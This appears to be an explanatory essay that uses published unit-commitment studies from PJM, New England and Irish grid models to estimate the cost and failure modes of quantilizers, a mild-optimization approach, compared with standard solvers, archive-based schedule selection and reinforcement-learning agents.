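According to *On MIP Formulations for the Unit Commitment Problem* (Knueven, Ostrowski and Watson, 2018), US grid operators switched to mixed-integer solvers one after another, beginning with PJM, which runs a large grid in the eastern United States. *Revisiting MIP Gaps and Pricing in RTO-scale Unit Commitment* (Eldridge and O'Neill, 2018) puts PJM's saving from the switch at $90 million a year. *Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment* (Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, 2018) builds a test case from PJM's 2009 power stations, in which the cheapest schedule for one day costs $29.5 million. If every day cost that much, the saving would be about 0.8% of the year's total.

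Better search may not account for all of this saving. Streiffert, Philbrick and Ott, who worked on the change at PJM and its software supplier, say the new solver also allowed a more accurate model of transmission limits. Their tests on identical problems isolate the effect of search better. On a day-ahead problem with 885 generating units, the old and new methods came within a few hundredths of a percent of each other. On a week-long problem, the old method stopped at $119.0 million while the new one found a schedule for $99.9 million, 16% less, although they say the two are usually much closer. In a third test, an older version of the mixed-integer solver hit its half-hour time limit with a result about 0.04% worse than the one a newer version found in under seven minutes.

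A weaker search therefore usually loses very little here, but it occasionally fails badly. Streiffert and colleagues regard a gap of 0.1% as acceptable for PJM's day-ahead market, and say that a schedule even 1% from optimal would not survive scrutiny by participating firms.

These percentages also depend on what the loss is divided by. *GO Competition Challenge 3* (2024) compares the best solutions from a grid-optimization contest with a theoretical limit. The gap was usually below 10% and often below 1% of market surplus, which is the value of electricity to consumers minus the cost of producing it. As a share of production cost, the same gap was typically between 10% and 1,000%.

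Almost none of the possible schedules come this close to the optimum. The PJM test case has 1,011 generators and 24 hours, so there are 24,264 on/off choices and about 10^7,304 combinations. Even if 10^7,000 of them were within 0.1% of the lowest cost, they would make up only one in 10^304. A quantilizer whose base distribution switched generators on and off at random would have almost no chance of choosing one at any practical q.

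A solver reaches near-optimal schedules by ruling out large groups of worse ones at a time. In the test by Eldridge and colleagues, the first complete schedule the solver found was already within 0.018% of the optimum. Stopping within 0.1% of the optimum therefore hardly restrains the search. If some schedule achieved a very low cost by causing a harm the model ignored, a solver with that tolerance could easily return it. Unlike a quantilizer, the solver places no upper limit on the probability of this happening.

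### Similar total costs, different payments

Schedules with nearly equal total costs can affect the firms involved very differently. In *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren used Lagrangian relaxation and data from New England's grid operator to produce eleven schedules for 276 generating units, with total costs 0.53% to 1.82% above the optimum. Each schedule changed the surplus of 109 to 141 units, where surplus is a unit's revenue minus its owner's declared costs. One unit lost $18,499 under the optimal schedule, but its result under the other eleven ranged from a loss of $1,183 to a gain of $4,187.

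Getting closer to the optimum did not reliably reduce these differences. One schedule from a mixed-integer solver cost $398 more than the optimum of $8.07 million, but it raised the price of electricity in one hour from $59.72 to $114.95 per megawatt-hour. In a more detailed version of the problem, a schedule 0.13% short of the optimum changed surpluses by an average of $0.04 per megawatt-hour, while another only 0.001% short changed them by $0.26.

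Eldridge and colleagues found the same pattern in the larger PJM case. They collected 100 schedules within 0.1% of the lowest cost. The most expensive cost about $28,000 more than the cheapest, but consumers' payments for energy ranged from $48.2 million to $55.9 million, a spread of about a quarter of the system's total cost. Eldridge and colleagues warn that the 100 schedules may not be representative, since the solver found most of them by continuing its original search and many differ only slightly.

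These payments are mostly transfers, so generators gain what consumers lose. They are still a measured example of an effect that the objective ignores and a tight limit on total cost does not control. Eldridge and O'Neill add that the solver is deterministic, so the same firms will probably win or lose again on days with similar conditions. A quantilizer's random draws would spread such effects around, at least among the schedules in its top fraction.

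The remedy that worked was a pricing rule under which prices did not depend on which schedule the operator picked. In Eldridge and O'Neill's comparison of 50 schedules, it reduced the average transfer from 4.5% to 0.19% of system cost.

### Choosing among past schedules

An archive of old schedules could serve as the base distribution that a solver lacks. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi (2026) test roughly this idea in *When Does Learned Constraint Selection Pay in Security-Constrained Optimisation*. For a new level of demand, their method looks up the 50 most similar past cases, tries the on/off decisions from each, and keeps the cheapest set that works. This resembles best-of-N sampling with N = 50, except that it picks candidates by similarity instead of drawing them at random.

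The table shows results for a test network with 19 units to switch on or off and no links between one hour and the next.

| Method | Extra cost | Cases where the schedule fails |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed schedule for all cases | 3.7–12% | 0% |
| Copy the most similar past schedule | 1.2–1.6% | 38–43% |
| Best of 50 similar past schedules | 0.05–0.07% | 0% |

The last row is about as close as published work comes to measuring the cost when the objective is correct, and that cost is tiny. Under quantilizer theory, the cost should be small when good candidates are common. They were common here because every schedule in the archive was optimal for its own demand, and similar demand calls for similar schedules.

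The method gives up less than a quantilizer would, though. It always keeps the best candidate, so it has no random draw and no cap on how often it uses any one schedule. With the archive of 300 past cases, a 0.02-quantilizer would choose at random among the best six schedules, and its loss would depend on how good all six were.

Random choices can be much more expensive if a system makes them separately for each part of a plan. Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026) trained AI agents to schedule 51 generators over 72 hours in a model of the Irish grid (*Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*). Agents that learned from scratch produced schedules costing 39–64% more than the optimum and switched on about twice as many generators as necessary. A simple rule that switches on the cheapest generators first came within 1.6–7% of the optimum, or 10–24% after adding a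 charge for unmet demand.

Pramita and O'Sullivan trace the excess to the agents' random exploration during training. An agent samples the decision for each generator independently. If a grid needs 20 generators in a given hour and each has a 1% chance of being off by accident, at least one will be missing about 18% of the time. Unmet demand costs over $12,500 per megawatt-hour, so an agent that explores this way does better if it keeps spare generators running. When the researchers added random noise to an agent that used few generators, it learned to use more.

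The 39–64% came from agents that were trying to minimize cost and learned badly, so it doesn't measure the cost of mild optimization. It does suggest that a quantilizer should draw whole schedules, whose parts already fit together. Agents that first imitated optimal schedules and then trained further in small steps came within 2.6% of the optimum, or about 5% when the charge for unmet demand is included.

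### When a near miss is worth nothing

Some tasks allow no partial success. A proof with one invalid step doesn't prove its theorem, and a timetable that puts two classes in the same room at once is unusable. If a fraction p of the base distribution succeeds at such a task, a q-quantilizer always succeeds when q is no larger than p, and succeeds with probability p/q otherwise. A 0.01-quantilizer is therefore certain to produce a valid proof only if at least one in a hundred human attempts is valid.

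Unit commitment becomes a task of this kind when a schedule has to work for a whole day. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi also tested 24-hour schedules in which a unit must stay on for several hours once it starts. On 3 of 43 test days for the smaller network and 5 of 30 for a larger one, none of the past schedules worked.

Trying more than 25 candidates didn't reduce the number of failed days, and even the full archive left the same days without a schedule. If each candidate had failed independently 40% of the time, all 25 would have failed about once in nine billion days. Instead, the failures were concentrated on days unlike any in the archive. On those days p was zero, so no value of q could have produced a workable schedule.

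An average cost would hide this. On the days when some past schedule worked, the extra cost was only 0.23% on the smaller network and 1.36% on the larger one. Both figures are approximate because the reference schedules could cost up to 5% more than the optimum. The simulated days had only eight basic demand patterns, so a similar day was easier to find in the archive than it would be on a real grid.

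Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi got a workable schedule on every test day by adding a step that repairs the schedules a neural network produces. Wherever a schedule would fail, the repair step switches on the cheapest spare units. The resulting schedules cost 2.9% more than the reference schedules on the smaller power network and 0.2% more on the larger one. But the repair step creates schedules that nobody has used before, so a quantilizer with the same step would lose its guarantee for those schedules.
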